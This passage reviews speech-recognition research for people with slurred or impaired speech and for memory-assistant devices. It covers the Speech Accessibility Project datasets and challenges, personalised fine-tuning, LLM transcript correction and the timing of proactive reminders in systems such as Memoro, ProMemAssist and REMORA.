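Mills and colleagues advise therapists to weigh the risks for each client before recommending a smart speaker for practice. They suggest checking whether the device recognises the client's speech about as well as other people do, whether it is causing distress, and whether progress has stalled. The first check is the most useful. If a daughter understands her father easily but Alexa doesn't, he needs a better recogniser or another way to give commands, and more exercises are unlikely to help much.

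### People the surveys probably missed

Nearly all reports about voice assistants from people with Parkinson's disease come from those for whom the assistants work at least tolerably. The 2019 survey was emailed to people already interested in research, and 72% of those who replied could do at least nine of eleven listed digital tasks. Thirty-nine owners had never used their assistant, so the questionnaire skipped the questions about how well it worked. People who had given up on voice assistants may not have thought the survey was meant for them.

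The focus groups in Belfast and the design workshops were open only to people with mild to moderate speech difficulties who had used a voice assistant. Both excluded anyone with moderate or severe cognitive impairment, although Parkinson's disease often leads to dementia in its later stages. They also excluded anyone with a history of another neurological disorder, which would rule out someone who had also had a stroke. These limits are understandable when participants have to follow a group discussion for an hour or more, but a very quiet voice and a failing memory are the two problems most likely to make a smart speaker fail.

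The workshops also required a laptop with a camera, and Mills and colleagues acknowledge that people with severe dysarthria or advanced Parkinson's disease were under-represented. The finding that 55% of users are satisfied most of the time therefore probably overstates satisfaction among people with Parkinson's disease in general. It is even weaker evidence about people who slur after a stroke, whose speech can change in a day and who may also have aphasia. A better survey would recruit through speech clinics and care homes, let carers help with the answers, and ask people who have stopped using an assistant why they stopped.

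## Training recognisers on slurred speech

In tests by Moure and colleagues, fine-tuning on recordings of impaired speech halved one model's errors, while a written note about the speaker's diagnosis barely reduced them. The recordings came from the Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and funded by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Such recordings used to be scarce. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon et al., 2025) reports that between 2008 and 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for repeatable tests held 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

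### Six hundred recordings per person

The Speech Accessibility Project recruited adults in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico who had Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke. Each person records up to 600 samples through an app. They read out sentences and commands like those people give Siri or Alexa, and answer questions such as "How would you spend a rainy day?" The project's *Frequently asked questions* lists the payment as $180 in Amazon gift codes, plus up to $90 for a carer who helps. State privacy laws rule out residents of Texas, Washington and Illinois, the university's home state.

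Many potential participants did not know about the Speech Accessibility Project or did not trust it, so the team recruited through nearly 15 partner organisations, whose staff often acted as mentors and reminded people to keep recording. In August 2025 the project reported that these partners had put it in touch with 4,500 people, of whom nearly 2,000 had enrolled (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025). It was about to stop recruiting for the five conditions, which do not include dementia, and start recruiting people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing.

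The five companies receive the recordings first. Other organisations can use them, including for commercial products, if they sign an agreement. The current package holds 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people, and about 65 organisations use it, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project*.

### The 2025 challenge

In 2025 the project ran a competition to see how well research teams' systems could recognise this speech. The organisers, Zheng and colleagues, used 415 hours of recordings from 524 people. They gave teams the recordings of 424 speakers and kept the other 100 speakers' recordings on a private server for testing, so no team could train on a voice used in the test. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the speech, because the project was recruiting only them while making most of the recordings.

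The organisers scored entries in two ways. The first was WER, with two allowances. They compared each transcript with one reference that kept the speaker's "um"s and false starts and another that left them out, and counted whichever gave fewer errors. They also capped the WER of any one recording at 100%. The second was a semantic score, which estimates how much of the meaning survives:

SemScore = 0.40 × logical agreement + 0.28 × similarity of meaning + 0.32 × similarity of sound

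Language models supply the first two parts by judging whether the correct sentence and the transcript imply each other and how close they are in meaning. The third part compares how the two would sound when read aloud. To set the weights, Zheng and colleagues asked six people to rate how well they could understand the speaker's meaning from sample transcripts, then chose the combination that best predicted the ratings.

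One of their examples shows why they wanted both scores. For "how do you spell exercise", one system wrote "how do you feel exercise", with a WER of 20% and a semantic score of 42%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", with a WER of 40% but a semantic score of 90%. Such reversals are common for single sentences, but across 29 leading entries the two scores ranked systems in nearly the same order.

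The baseline was Whisper large-v2 without extra training, with a WER of 17.8% and a semantic score of 75.9%. The newer Whisper large-v3 did worse, with a WER of 22.8%. Of 22 teams, 12 beat the baseline's WER. A team from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan won on both measures, with a WER of 8.11% and a semantic score of 88.4%. At these rates, the baseline would get about one word wrong in every six-word light command, and the winning system about one word wrong in every two such commands.

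The winning system's average WER for speakers with Parkinson's disease was 9.6%, but the standard deviation between speakers was 14 percentage points, so a minority must have had much higher error rates.

### How the leading entries adapted a general recogniser

The leading teams all started from a large public recogniser, either Whisper or Parakeet, which the chip company NVIDIA released. Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, explain the reasoning behind the winning entry. Researchers on dysarthric speech had usually started from models that learn first from sound without transcripts. The Toyohashi team expected better results from a model that was already very accurate on ordinary speech, and adapted it as follows:

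1. They took Parakeet-TDT, which has 1.1 billion parameters.
2. They cut long recordings into sentences. Software lined up the human transcript with the sound, a step called forced alignment, to find where each sentence began and ended. This gave them more usable training clips.
3. They fine-tuned the model. In fine-tuning, the recogniser transcribes a clip, the training software measures how far the result is from the human transcript, and it shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. This repeats over many thousands of clips. The team also altered some of the clips artificially, so that the model would cope with voices it had not met.
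4. They saved copies of the model at several points in training and averaged their parameters. The result is a single model that runs no slower than any of the copies.

The second-placed team cut recordings into 15-second pieces and trained Whisper partly on transcripts that a recogniser had produced. The third-placed team added rules to remove hallucinations, and the fourth had an LLM correct the transcripts.

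Long recordings need this care because Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time and tends to repeat or invent text beyond that, as Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*. They fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper on an early release of the project's recordings, all from people with Parkinson's disease, and tested it on new speakers. The WER was 7.9% for assistant commands, 8.1% for other read sentences and 19.3% for spontaneous answers. It was 30.5% for the speakers whom a general recogniser transcribed least accurately.

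Singh and colleagues then tested the same model on TORGO, whose eight speakers have cerebral palsy or ALS, and got an average WER of 39.6%. They consider this a surprising degree of transfer from one illness to another, but they give no figure for the model before fine-tuning. In Alsayegh and Masood's benchmark, Whisper large-v3 without fine-tuning averaged about 32% on the same eight people. The two tests used different recordings and different sizes of Whisper, so fine-tuning may have helped, but these numbers don't show that it did. A recogniser trained only on Parkinson's speech therefore can't be assumed to work for someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke.

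### The 2026 challenge

For the second challenge, the organisers assembled a larger and more balanced collection. People with Parkinson's disease now make up about a third of the training speakers and only 13 of the 193 people in the hidden test sets. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced that the competition was one of 16 chosen for the 2026 competition track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

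The Speech Accessibility Project's SAPC2 challenge has two tracks, according to the *SAPC2 website*. In one, systems transcribe complete recordings and are scored only on accuracy. In the other, they transcribe while the person is speaking, and the organisers also time how soon the first and last words appear. Teams share $10,000 if no other entry is both faster and more accurate than theirs. The main score is character error rate instead of word error rate, because the organisers consider it closer to human judgement and more sensitive to how words sound. By that measure, writing "lite" for "light" is a smaller error than writing "lamp".

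Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, describe an entry that used much the same method as the 2025 winner. They fine-tuned the same Parakeet model on about 950 hours of the project's speech and averaged several versions. On the first hidden test set, their entry had a character error rate of 7.81%, against 15.26% for the organisers' baseline, and a word error rate of 11.7%, against 21.5%.

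They also looked at who benefited. They divided 124 speakers whose voices were not in the training data into four groups by how badly Whisper understood them, then compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. Forming the groups with one recogniser and measuring the gain on another avoids the selection effect that may have inflated Moure and colleagues' gains on hard recordings. These are the results for sentences that did not appear in the training data:

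| CER under Whisper | Speakers | Parakeet before | Parakeet after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Training helped most for the speakers whom the untrained system understood worst. These speakers were about a fifth of the total, and the trained system still got nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts wrong, so it would recognise few of their commands correctly.

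The team's live entries were almost as accurate (about 8% CER) and ran on ordinary processors without a graphics card. The fastest produced its first word after about 0.4 seconds and its final text about 0.4 seconds after the recording ended. Those delays would feel short in conversation, but the second is measured from the end of the recording, so it excludes the time a smart speaker needs to detect that someone with slow or halting speech has finished.

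Another model tuned on the same data learned an error from its transcripts. Its developer's page, dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, explains that many of the project's transcripts begin with a question, in square brackets, that the app displayed on screen but the speaker never read out. The first release trained on these transcripts unchanged, so it learned to add such questions to its output. Its WER on the challenge's hidden test was 32%, compared with 17% for the model it started from. The developer had expected 13%, because the transcripts used for checking contained the same unspoken questions.

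### Sentences the recogniser had already seen

Participants in the project read many of the same prompts, so a test recording may contain a sentence that the recogniser has already met in someone else's voice. To see how much this matters, Nguyen and colleagues trained one model while holding back some recordings from 300 of its training speakers. They could then compare familiar and unfamiliar sentences for familiar and unfamiliar people (figures are CER):

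| | Sentence in the training data | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker in the training data | 1.45% | 5.02% |
| New speaker | 2.58% | 6.42% |

Recognition improved more when the training data included the same sentence than when it included the same speaker. The repeated sentences were not easier to begin with. Before fine-tuning, Parakeet had a CER of 16.2% on new speakers' recordings of them and 9.9% on the other sentences. Fine-tuning removed 84% of the errors on repeated sentences and 35% of those on new ones. Part of the gap comes from length, since many of the repeated prompts are short commands, but with lengths matched the repeated sentences still had about 40% fewer errors.

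A test that reuses training sentences makes a recogniser look better than it will be in use. The 2025 challenge removed repeated sentences from its tests, so the winner's word error rate (WER) of 8.11% measures performance on new sentences. By contrast, dys-asr's corrected model has a WER of 11.5% on a set of 47,929 recordings, and Nguyen and colleagues found that 78% of the recordings in that set contained sentences from their training data.

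The lower figure may be the relevant one for someone who mostly gives a smart speaker stock commands, such as "turn off the bedroom light" or "set a timer for ten minutes". These commands are much the same in every home, so it helps to train a recogniser on recordings of hundreds of people with dysarthria saying them. The higher figure applies when a person says something of their own, such as "remind me to ring Siobhan about the boiler".

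The WER for requests that people make up as they speak is probably higher than 6.42%. Most of the new sentences in these tests are read from a screen or answer a question that the speaker has just seen. In Singh and colleagues' results, spontaneous answers had more than twice the WER of commands, although some of the difference arose because the answers ran up to two minutes. People with Parkinson's disease also tend to speak less clearly without a text to follow, as when they use a voice assistant at home.

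### A recogniser for one person

A personalised recogniser learns one person's speech patterns from their own recordings. Google's Project Euphonia did much of the early work. Its researchers showed in 2019 that fine-tuning on a single speaker greatly reduces errors, and in 2021 that such models could sometimes outperform human listeners on short phrases, according to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026). Google then tested an Android app, Project Relate, which asked people to record 500 phrases. The Israeli company Voiceitt has sold a similar app, and linked it to Alexa in the early 2020s.

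Paulo Condado, who has cerebral palsy, and his former teacher Fernando Lobo fine-tuned Whisper to recognise Condado's speech. Lobo couldn't understand him at first, so a classmate had to repeat his questions aloud. Lobo learned to understand him over months or years, and the two reasoned that a machine could learn too. They trained Whisper on a few hundred of Condado's sentences, using home computer equipment. On 100 new sentences, the word error rate of the large Whisper model fell from 30% to 12%. An app now turns his speech into text and reads it out in a synthetic voice so that strangers can understand him.

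A harder case comes from Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*. A German speaker whose dysarthria probably results from a viral brain disease read fairy tales aloud at home for 92 hours in total, with long breaks because the effort was so great. The speaker then used the resulting recogniser in a phone app and corrected its mistakes, which produced a second test made of everyday speech. Table entries are WERs, and a dash marks a combination that would not be a fair test or that has no published figure:

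| Training recordings | Fairy tales | Everyday speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All the fairy tales (about 90 hours) | – | 7.8% |
| Fairy tales and corrections (98.6 hours) | 9.7% | – |

At the average length of these recordings, 1.4 hours is about 350 clips, similar to Condado's total. That was enough to make useless transcripts of fairy tales fairly good. But everyday speech, which differs from the training text, still had more than twice the error rate and needed thousands of clips to catch up. Someone who only wants to control lamps and a radio could manage with far fewer clips by recording the exact commands. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the CER was 0.75% when people repeated sentences they had recorded for training. Nguyen and colleagues treat the value of a user's own recordings as a hypothesis, but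 it would be easy to test on the people whom general training helps least.

Researchers disagree about which parts of the recogniser to retrain. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which Condado and Lobo used, freezes the original model and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. It needs less memory and is less likely to memorise a small set of recordings. LoRA made 15% to 39% more errors than full fine-tuning on the same recordings for Huber and colleagues' speaker, perhaps because the speech was too unlike the model's original training data. In *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*, Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2025) adapted to many speakers at once, and a variant of LoRA did better than full fine-tuning.

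*Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling* (2025) found that retraining only Whisper's encoder, which turns sound into an internal representation, worked better than also retraining its decoder, which turns that representation into words. This makes sense because dysarthria changes how words sound but not which words a person chooses. In the same experiments, training on general dysarthric speech produced a somewhat larger improvement (30.5%) than training on the individual's own speech (23.6%), so the project's recordings and a person's own complement each other.

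None of these personalised recognisers has been tested on a voice that gets worse over time, which is the most important test for people with ALS or Parkinson's disease. If a recogniser is trained on the speech of a person with ALS in January, by summer that person may have lost some consonants and have less breath for recording new samples. Corrections made in daily use, as in the German app, could supply fresh recordings without extra reading sessions. Wagner and colleagues generated artificial dysarthric speech to add to their training data, which cut errors by up to a further 7%. Artificial speech at several levels of severity might prepare a recogniser for later changes. Both ideas need testing in a study that follows the same people for a year or more.

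### What has reached products

All five companies behind the project have committed to using its recordings in their products. Microsoft was the first to report results. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) announced in January 2025 that Microsoft's Azure speech service had become 18% to 60% more accurate on non-standard English speech, depending on the speaker's disability. The announcement gives no error rates, so it is unclear how usable the service became. Microsoft also checked that the change did not make recognition worse for typical speakers.

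Azure is a service for software developers, so its improvement reaches users only through other companies' products. Zoom compared several such services on the project's recordings and found a WER of 5.7% for its own Scribe, 12.0% for Microsoft's best service, and 21.7% for OpenAI's gpt-realtime-whisper. Zoom did no tuning for this test, but the recordings are available to commercial developers and the prompts repeat, so any company that had trained on them would have an advantage.

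In 2024, Apple added a phone setting called Listen for Atypical Speech, along with Vocal Shortcuts, which lets a person teach the phone a sound or phrase that starts an action. Both are easier to set up than anything in the research papers. An app like Condado's, which repeats the speaker's words in a clear synthetic voice, could in principle help someone speak to Alexa as well as to a shop assistant, though nobody seems to have tested this with older users.

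Project Euphonia has released its tools, including an app for recording phrases. Condado and Lobo point out that the tools suit developers better than the people who need the recogniser, and that by default they send recordings to Google's servers. Condado's version keeps everything on his own machine. Huber and colleagues run theirs on a remote server for speed, so it stops working without an internet connection.

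### Correction by a language model

An LLM can also correct a transcript after the recogniser has finished. Suppose someone asks a pharmacy's assistant "how many refills" and the recogniser writes "how many rafelles". The LLM doesn't receive the audio, but it can guess the right word from the words that usually follow "how many". But it may also change a sentence that was already correct, or turn a garbled one into something fluent that the person did not mean.

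In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on 130,000 pairs of recogniser transcripts and correct ones, then let it correct everything. On TORGO's mild and moderate speakers, whose recordings were not used in training, the word error rate (WER) rose from 10.8% to 20.0%. In one of the project's prompts, the recogniser correctly wrote "cub bear teased his papa" and the LLM changed "teased" to "asked". Its training data contained forms of "ask" 424 times and forms of "tease" seven times.

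To limit this, Hernandez and colleagues gave the LLM a confidence score for each word. At each moment, a recogniser spreads its probability over a list of possible word pieces. If nearly all of it falls on one piece, the recogniser is confident. The basic version of the score is

F = 1 − H / ln V, where H = −Σ p ln p

p is the probability of each piece and V is the number of pieces on the list. H, the entropy, is zero when one piece has all the probability and largest when every piece is equally likely, so F runs from 1 down to 0. Scores cluster near 1. With 1,000 pieces, an even split between "on" and "off" gives F = 1 − 0.69/6.91, or 0.90, even though the recogniser's choice between the two is no better than a coin toss. Hernandez and colleagues used a variant that they could adjust to be more sensitive, partly because recognisers are often overconfident.

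They then trained the LLM on transcripts with the score printed after every word, and told it that low-scoring words were more likely to be wrong. It left "teased", which had a score of 0.99, alone. These are the WERs for the three test sets:

| | No correction | LLM corrects everything | LLM sees confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project recordings, repeated sentences | 15.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
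| Project recordings, new sentences | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| TORGO | 10.8% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

Confidence scores removed most of the harm, but there was little benefit on new sentences. The large gains came only on sentences in the LLM's training data, which it could reproduce from a garbled prompt. An older adult's own requests would not be in that data, so the LLM could not correct them this way.

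The LLM improved 24% of the new sentences that the recogniser was unsure about, but it still made 12% of them worse. The harm to a user depends on which words change, since replacing "what" with "what's" doesn't affect the answer, but replacing the name of a medicine could change it greatly. Confidence scores also can't flag words that the recogniser got wrong but was certain about.

Only the person speaking knows for sure what they said, so the German app shows them the transcript in large type and lets them correct it before the phone reads it out. A smart speaker without a screen would have to repeat the request aloud and wait for a "yes" or "no".

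## Assistants that help without a spoken request

Training a recogniser on slurred speech makes spoken requests more likely to work, but some researchers have instead tried to remove the need for them. In queryless assistance, the software infers from context what help a person needs, so the person doesn't have to put a request into words or repeat it if the request fails.

In *Memoro*, Zulfikar, Chan and Maes (2024) compared help given without a spoken request with answers to spoken questions. Memoro is a wearable memory assistant from the MIT Media Lab, and its three creators later worked on MemPal. Memoro has no camera. Its bone-conduction headset picks up conversation and plays answers that only the wearer hears.

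### From an unfinished sentence to an answer

Memoro has two modes. In Query Mode, the wearer holds down a button and asks a short question, such as "What was the third thing?" In Queryless Mode, the wearer only presses the button. Suppose a shopper tells a supermarket employee "I have bought eggs and bread but need to buy" and can't think of the last item. Memoro then works as follows:

1. The headset has been picking up everything that the wearer and others say, and Google's speech recogniser has been transcribing it.
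2. The software keeps the latest 75 characters of the transcript, roughly 14 words, as the current context. Older text moves in blocks into a store of memories. The software also stores a numerical code for each block's meaning, so that a search for "outdoor hobbies" can find "he likes to hike".
3. When the wearer presses the button, a large language model (GPT-3) takes the current context and writes the question that the wearer probably wants to ask, such as "What else do I need to buy?"
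4. The software finds the ten stored blocks closest in meaning to the question and the context.
5. The model answers from those blocks, then shortens the answer to the words that the wearer is missing.
6. A synthetic voice says "bananas", and the shopper finishes the sentence.

Only the third step is particular to Queryless Mode. In Query Mode, the wearer's spoken question takes its place.

Queryless Mode still requires the wearer to notice that they are stuck and press the button. Zulfikar and colleagues chose this design partly because earlier research had found that most people in a conversation preferred suggestions on demand to unrequested ones.

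### Twenty young adults in conversation

The 20 participants, aged 18 to 32 (average 23), all had normal hearing and were fluent or native speakers of English. They listened to recordings of four fictional people introducing themselves. Each recording lasted about two minutes and contained more detail than anyone could easily remember. After doing some maths as a distraction, they discussed each person with a researcher, who asked questions such as which three board games the person liked best.

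Each participant had four conversations: one without any aid, one in each of Memoro's two modes, and one with a baseline version that required complete questions and answered in full sentences. A keyboard key served as the button.

| | Baseline | Query Mode | Queryless Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times used | 102 | 150 | 140 |
| Correct answer | 80.3% | 84.0% | 70.7% |
| Correctly reported having no answer | 11.7% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
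| Wrong because of speech recognition | 3.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Wrong for other reasons | 2.9% | 6.7% | 23.5% |
| Time to ask | 3.4 s | 2.9 s | – |
| Wait for the answer | 1.4 s | 1.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 69 | 80 | 77 |

Queryless Mode took about half as long as Query Mode (2.3 seconds against 4.2) but gave more than three times as many wrong answers for reasons other than speech recognition. Zulfikar and colleagues attribute the extra errors to the model guessing the wrong question. One participant, listing a man's favourite authors, said "Neil Gaiman and Ursula" and wanted the surname Le Guin. The model guessed that the participant was asking about the man's hobbies and interests.

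Half of the participants still liked Queryless Mode best, mostly because it interrupted the conversation least. One found it "difficult and rude" to question a device while talking to somebody. Some who preferred Query Mode cited its accuracy, and one thought it was more polite because the other person could tell what was going on.

Participants also rated their confidence in their recall much higher with Memoro (77 out of 100 in Queryless Mode and 80 in Query Mode) than without it (43). The researchers didn't count how many details each person got right.

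The study included no older adults and nobody with a memory impairment. Four participants preferred to have no aid, including the only two who rated their listening memory as extremely good, so people with worse memories might value Memoro more. Zulfikar and colleagues suggest testing it with older adults, who more often have a word on the tip of their tongue.

### Speech recognition without a question

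Speech recognition caused only about four of the 140 Queryless interactions to fail, but this is limited evidence that the mode solves the problem of misheard requests, because the speakers were young and fluent and were talking in a laboratory. The memories came from scripted recordings, and Memoro added nothing to its store during the conversations. In daily life, the recogniser would have to transcribe both the memories and the current context, often from the voice of the person who has trouble being understood.

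Suppose a woman with slurred speech mentions on Monday that Maureen is coming to stay, and the recogniser transcribes the name as "Doreen". On Wednesday she says "I have to get the spare room ready for" and presses the button. Even if the model predicts her question correctly, the headset says "Doreen" because of Monday's transcription error.

The guess is also fragile because it depends on so few words. For speakers with severe dysarthria, Alsayegh and Masood found that every recogniser they tested got more than half the words wrong. At that rate, at least seven of the 14 words in Memoro's current context would be wrong. A person using Query Mode can rephrase the question, but in Queryless Mode, pressing the button again without saying anything more would probably produce the same wrong guess, because Zulfikar and colleagues set the model to always give its most likely output.

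A language model can work around some recognition errors. In one conversation, the recogniser wrote that a woman's house "has full Venture bedroom and also and", and Memoro still worked out that the participant wanted more of the house's features. It also described the stained-glass windows as blue, but they are black in the script. Zulfikar and colleagues don't say whether the recogniser or the language model changed the colour.

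Memoro also transcribes the other person in the conversation, which could help a wearer whose speech is unclear. If a friend asks "What's your grandson called?", the question is in the transcript even if the recogniser can't make out the reply. But the friend is farther from the microphone than the wearer, and distance adds echo. When Jawaid and colleagues added a mild room echo to clean recordings, their recogniser's word error rate (WER) rose from 5.7% to 10.0%.

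The team has since built a second version and tested it with older adults, according to MIT Media Lab's *Memoro*. Ten people aged 60 to 86 wore it for 10 days, during which it recorded over 140 hours of speech. They used its memory functions more than 460 times, or nearly five times per person per day. Memoro V2 also gives unprompted reminders of things the wearer has said they will do. These reminders depend even more on the recogniser, because a misheard "Thursday" produces a reminder for the wrong day without the wearer asking for one. The project summary doesn't report transcription accuracy or whether any participant had a strong accent or a speech impairment.

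### Reminders triggered by entering a room

An assistant could avoid relying on the wearer's speech by responding to other signals, such as signs of confusion. Maniar and colleagues suggest that a later version of MemPal could detect these, but they did not build this feature. Such signals might show when a person needs help, but not what help they need. Someone who looks puzzled in the hall may want their keys or may be wondering whether it will rain.

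MemPal does include a simpler kind of unprompted help. A user or carer types a safety task into an app and assigns it to a room, for example turning off the stove in the kitchen. When the camera has placed the wearer in that room for ten seconds, the headset asks "Did you remember to turn the stove off?" A language model then checks MemPal's diary of recent activity, and the app marks the task as complete if the diary shows it was done. The wearer doesn't have to speak, so accent and slurring don't affect the reminder.

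Eleven of the 15 people in the object-finding study tried the reminders during a break. MemPal handled 28 of 33 reminders correctly (85%). It missed the activity in four of the other cases and detected the wrong activity in one. The 85% figure measures how well the camera and vision model followed what people did, not whether the reminders came at useful moments or whether anyone would have forgotten the stove without them.

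If MemPal fails to detect that someone has turned off the stove, they may check it unnecessarily. If it fails to detect that they have taken their medication, they could take a second dose. The reminders also cover only the risks that somebody thought to type in.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

An assistant that starts conversations itself has to judge many moments, and in most of them the person needs nothing. In a hypothetical example, if someone needs help five times a day, and the assistant catches 90% of those times but also wrongly triggers at 2% of 500 other moments, it will give 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 useful prompts a day and 500 × 0.02 = 10 unwanted ones. It judges about 98% of all moments correctly, but more than two thirds of its prompts are unwanted.

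| Real needs caught | False triggers at other moments | Useful prompts a day | Unwanted prompts a day | Share of prompts that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 3 | 1 | 75% |

The cautious assistant in the last row misses two real needs a day, but the person has reason to listen when it speaks. Slurred speech could make the trade-off worse for any assistant that relies on transcripts, since transcription errors could hide a real need or produce text that looks like one. Memoro's button avoids unwanted prompts because the wearer decides when to ask for help.

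Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMemAssist*, tried to choose better moments by estimating how occupied the wearer's mind is. Their smart glasses have a camera and a microphone. The software keeps a list of up to seven things that the wearer has recently seen or heard, as a rough model of working memory, the short-term store that people use for what they are doing now. When a language model proposes a message, the software gives it a score:

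Utility = (0.6 × importance + 0.4 × relevance) − (displacement + interference)

Each term ranges from 0 to 1. Importance is the language model's rating of the message, and relevance measures how closely the message relates to what the wearer is doing. Displacement is the value of the item that the message would push off the list. Interference is higher when the message has little to do with other speech that the wearer is keeping in mind. The software delivers a message at once if it scores above 0.75, drops it if it scores 0 or below, and otherwise holds it and scores it again later.

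For example, a reminder to take a tablet might have an importance of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8, which gives 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86. If the wearer is clearing the table and the two costs total 0.1, the score is 0.76 and the reminder plays immediately. If a visitor is telling a long story and the costs total 0.6, the score is 0.26 and the reminder waits.

Twelve research engineers and scientists, 36 years old on average, tested the ProMemAssist glasses while doing tasks such as laying a table or packing for a trip. They also tested a version in which a language model alone decided when to speak. Participants responded positively to 32 of the 130 messages that ProMemAssist delivered immediately (24.6%) and to 31 of the 332 that the comparison version delivered (9.3%).

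ProMemAssist's scoring rule held back or dropped 88 messages, which accounts for only part of the difference in message counts. The remaining difference of 114 arose because the system generated fewer messages in the first place, mainly as a result of registering fewer new events. Participants were significantly less frustrated with ProMemAssist (2.3 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale), but their ratings of timing and interruption did not differ significantly.

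The glasses would need adjusting for older adults with memory problems. The model assumes that people hold seven items in memory for up to 30 seconds. Someone with memory loss may hold fewer items for less time, so an interruption could disrupt them more than the score reflects. The software also uses Whisper to transcribe speech, so slurring would put wrong items on the list. It sometimes mistook the experimenter's actions for the wearer's, an error that could be common in a home with a carer.

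Pu and colleagues argue that an unnecessary interruption is often worse than a missed chance to help, except in emergencies such as a fire. *Memento* (2026) describes a memory assistant that displays information in the user's surroundings through augmented reality. Its multi-day test simply limited unasked prompts to one every 24 hours. Users liked the prompts, but with that limit the assistant would miss at least four needs a day for the person in the example above.

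Even recent models have difficulty choosing the right moment to help. The benchmark in *MemoProAgent* (2026) pairs first-person video with a year of personal memories, and a system gets credit only if it gives the right help at the right time and stays silent otherwise. The paper's method, which checks whether a memory is both relevant and worth an interruption, raised strict accuracy from below 10% to 38% with GPT-5.3-Chat and to 42.4% after some extra training. *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a similar benchmark, lists false alarms and late starts among current models' failures.

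### REMORA on an ordinary phone

Jawaid and colleagues designed their memory assistant, REMORA, to stay silent by default. It transcribes conversations that people have agreed to record, labels who is speaking, and extracts tasks, appointments, names, instructions and where people put things. Each item keeps a link to the conversation it came from. When users ask questions, REMORA answers only from its records, and if it can't, it reports that the memory isn't available.

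It can also offer a cue unasked if the situation passes three checks:

- The recent conversation must contain enough for the software to form a clear question.
- A search must find a stored record that bears on the question.
- The cue must not repeat what someone has just said, or reveal aloud something that came from another person.

The second check can fail because, as Jawaid and colleagues point out, a search returns the best matches in the store even when none of them is relevant. They had not yet set a minimum score for matches, so the system relied on the language model to detect when the records didn't answer the question. They consider adding a minimum score the most important improvement to make.

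REMORA runs on a phone or in a web browser. Memoro, MemPal and ProMemAssist all need a wearable device, and Jawaid and colleagues argue that this excludes people who can't obtain or tolerate one, including many with the greatest need. That is plausible for someone with dementia, who might take off an unfamiliar headset. But their own survey offers little support for it, since 38 of the 50 respondents were neutral about or comfortable with a wearable device, although they were responding to a description and had not tried one. A phone also has a drawback for people with weak voices, because it may be on a table or in a pocket, while a headset is near the mouth.

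Ten people with self-reported memory difficulties tried REMORA in a pilot study. They recorded short scripted conversations and later asked for details such as a name, a deadline or an object's location. Direct questions usually retrieved the right memory, but background noise and overlapping speech caused problems. All six scenarios ended with a question from the participant, so the pilot provides little evidence about the cues REMORA gives without being asked. Jawaid and colleagues built a test with 250 questions, 70 of which have no answer in the recorded conversations, but they had not yet measured how often REMORA finds the right record, how often it correctly declines to answer, or how long it takes.

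### Prompts that a person can't check

In Memoro's study, people who got a wrong answer to a spoken question could tell it was wrong and ask again, because they had good memories and had heard the information a few minutes earlier. Someone with memory loss might repeat the wrong name to a friend. If the assistant prompts them without being asked, they also have to work out what the prompt refers to and whether it still applies. Some Baltimore participants asked "What am I supposed to do?" when an Alexa reminder went off, even though they had set it themselves.

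A wrong prompt, like a wrong answer about a lost object, does less harm if the person can check it. Someone asked "Did you remember to turn the stove off?" can look at the stove, but "You haven't taken your tablet" is much harder to check without a pill box that shows which days are empty. It therefore makes sense for an assistant to phrase unrequested prompts as questions about things the person can see, and to leave medication reminders to a device that records when someone opens it.

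Correct prompts can also fail. Carers told Maniar and colleagues that people with dementia often ignored written reminders, and one warned that notes left up too long become "white noise". Another said that spoken reminders often provoked a combative response, because the person was sure the task didn't need doing. People would presumably ignore or resist an assistant sooner if it prompted them ten times a day for no reason.

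One carer had more success with a whiteboard opposite her mother's chair. It showed her mother's name, where she was and what would happen next, and her mother learned to look at it when she was confused. Her mother could get help without asking aloud, and the board never interrupted her.

It is also hard to tell from an assistant's records whether its prompts work. *Remindful* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2026) tested a reminder system in the homes of two people with dementia and their carers. The system reassured the carers and helped the households to coordinate. But an unanswered reminder could mean that the person had forgotten the task, that the reminder didn't fit the household's routine, or that the device had failed. Other people in the home also affected the records. An assistant that treats every unanswered prompt as a forgotten task would repeat many prompts unnecessarily.

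### Recording everyone, all day

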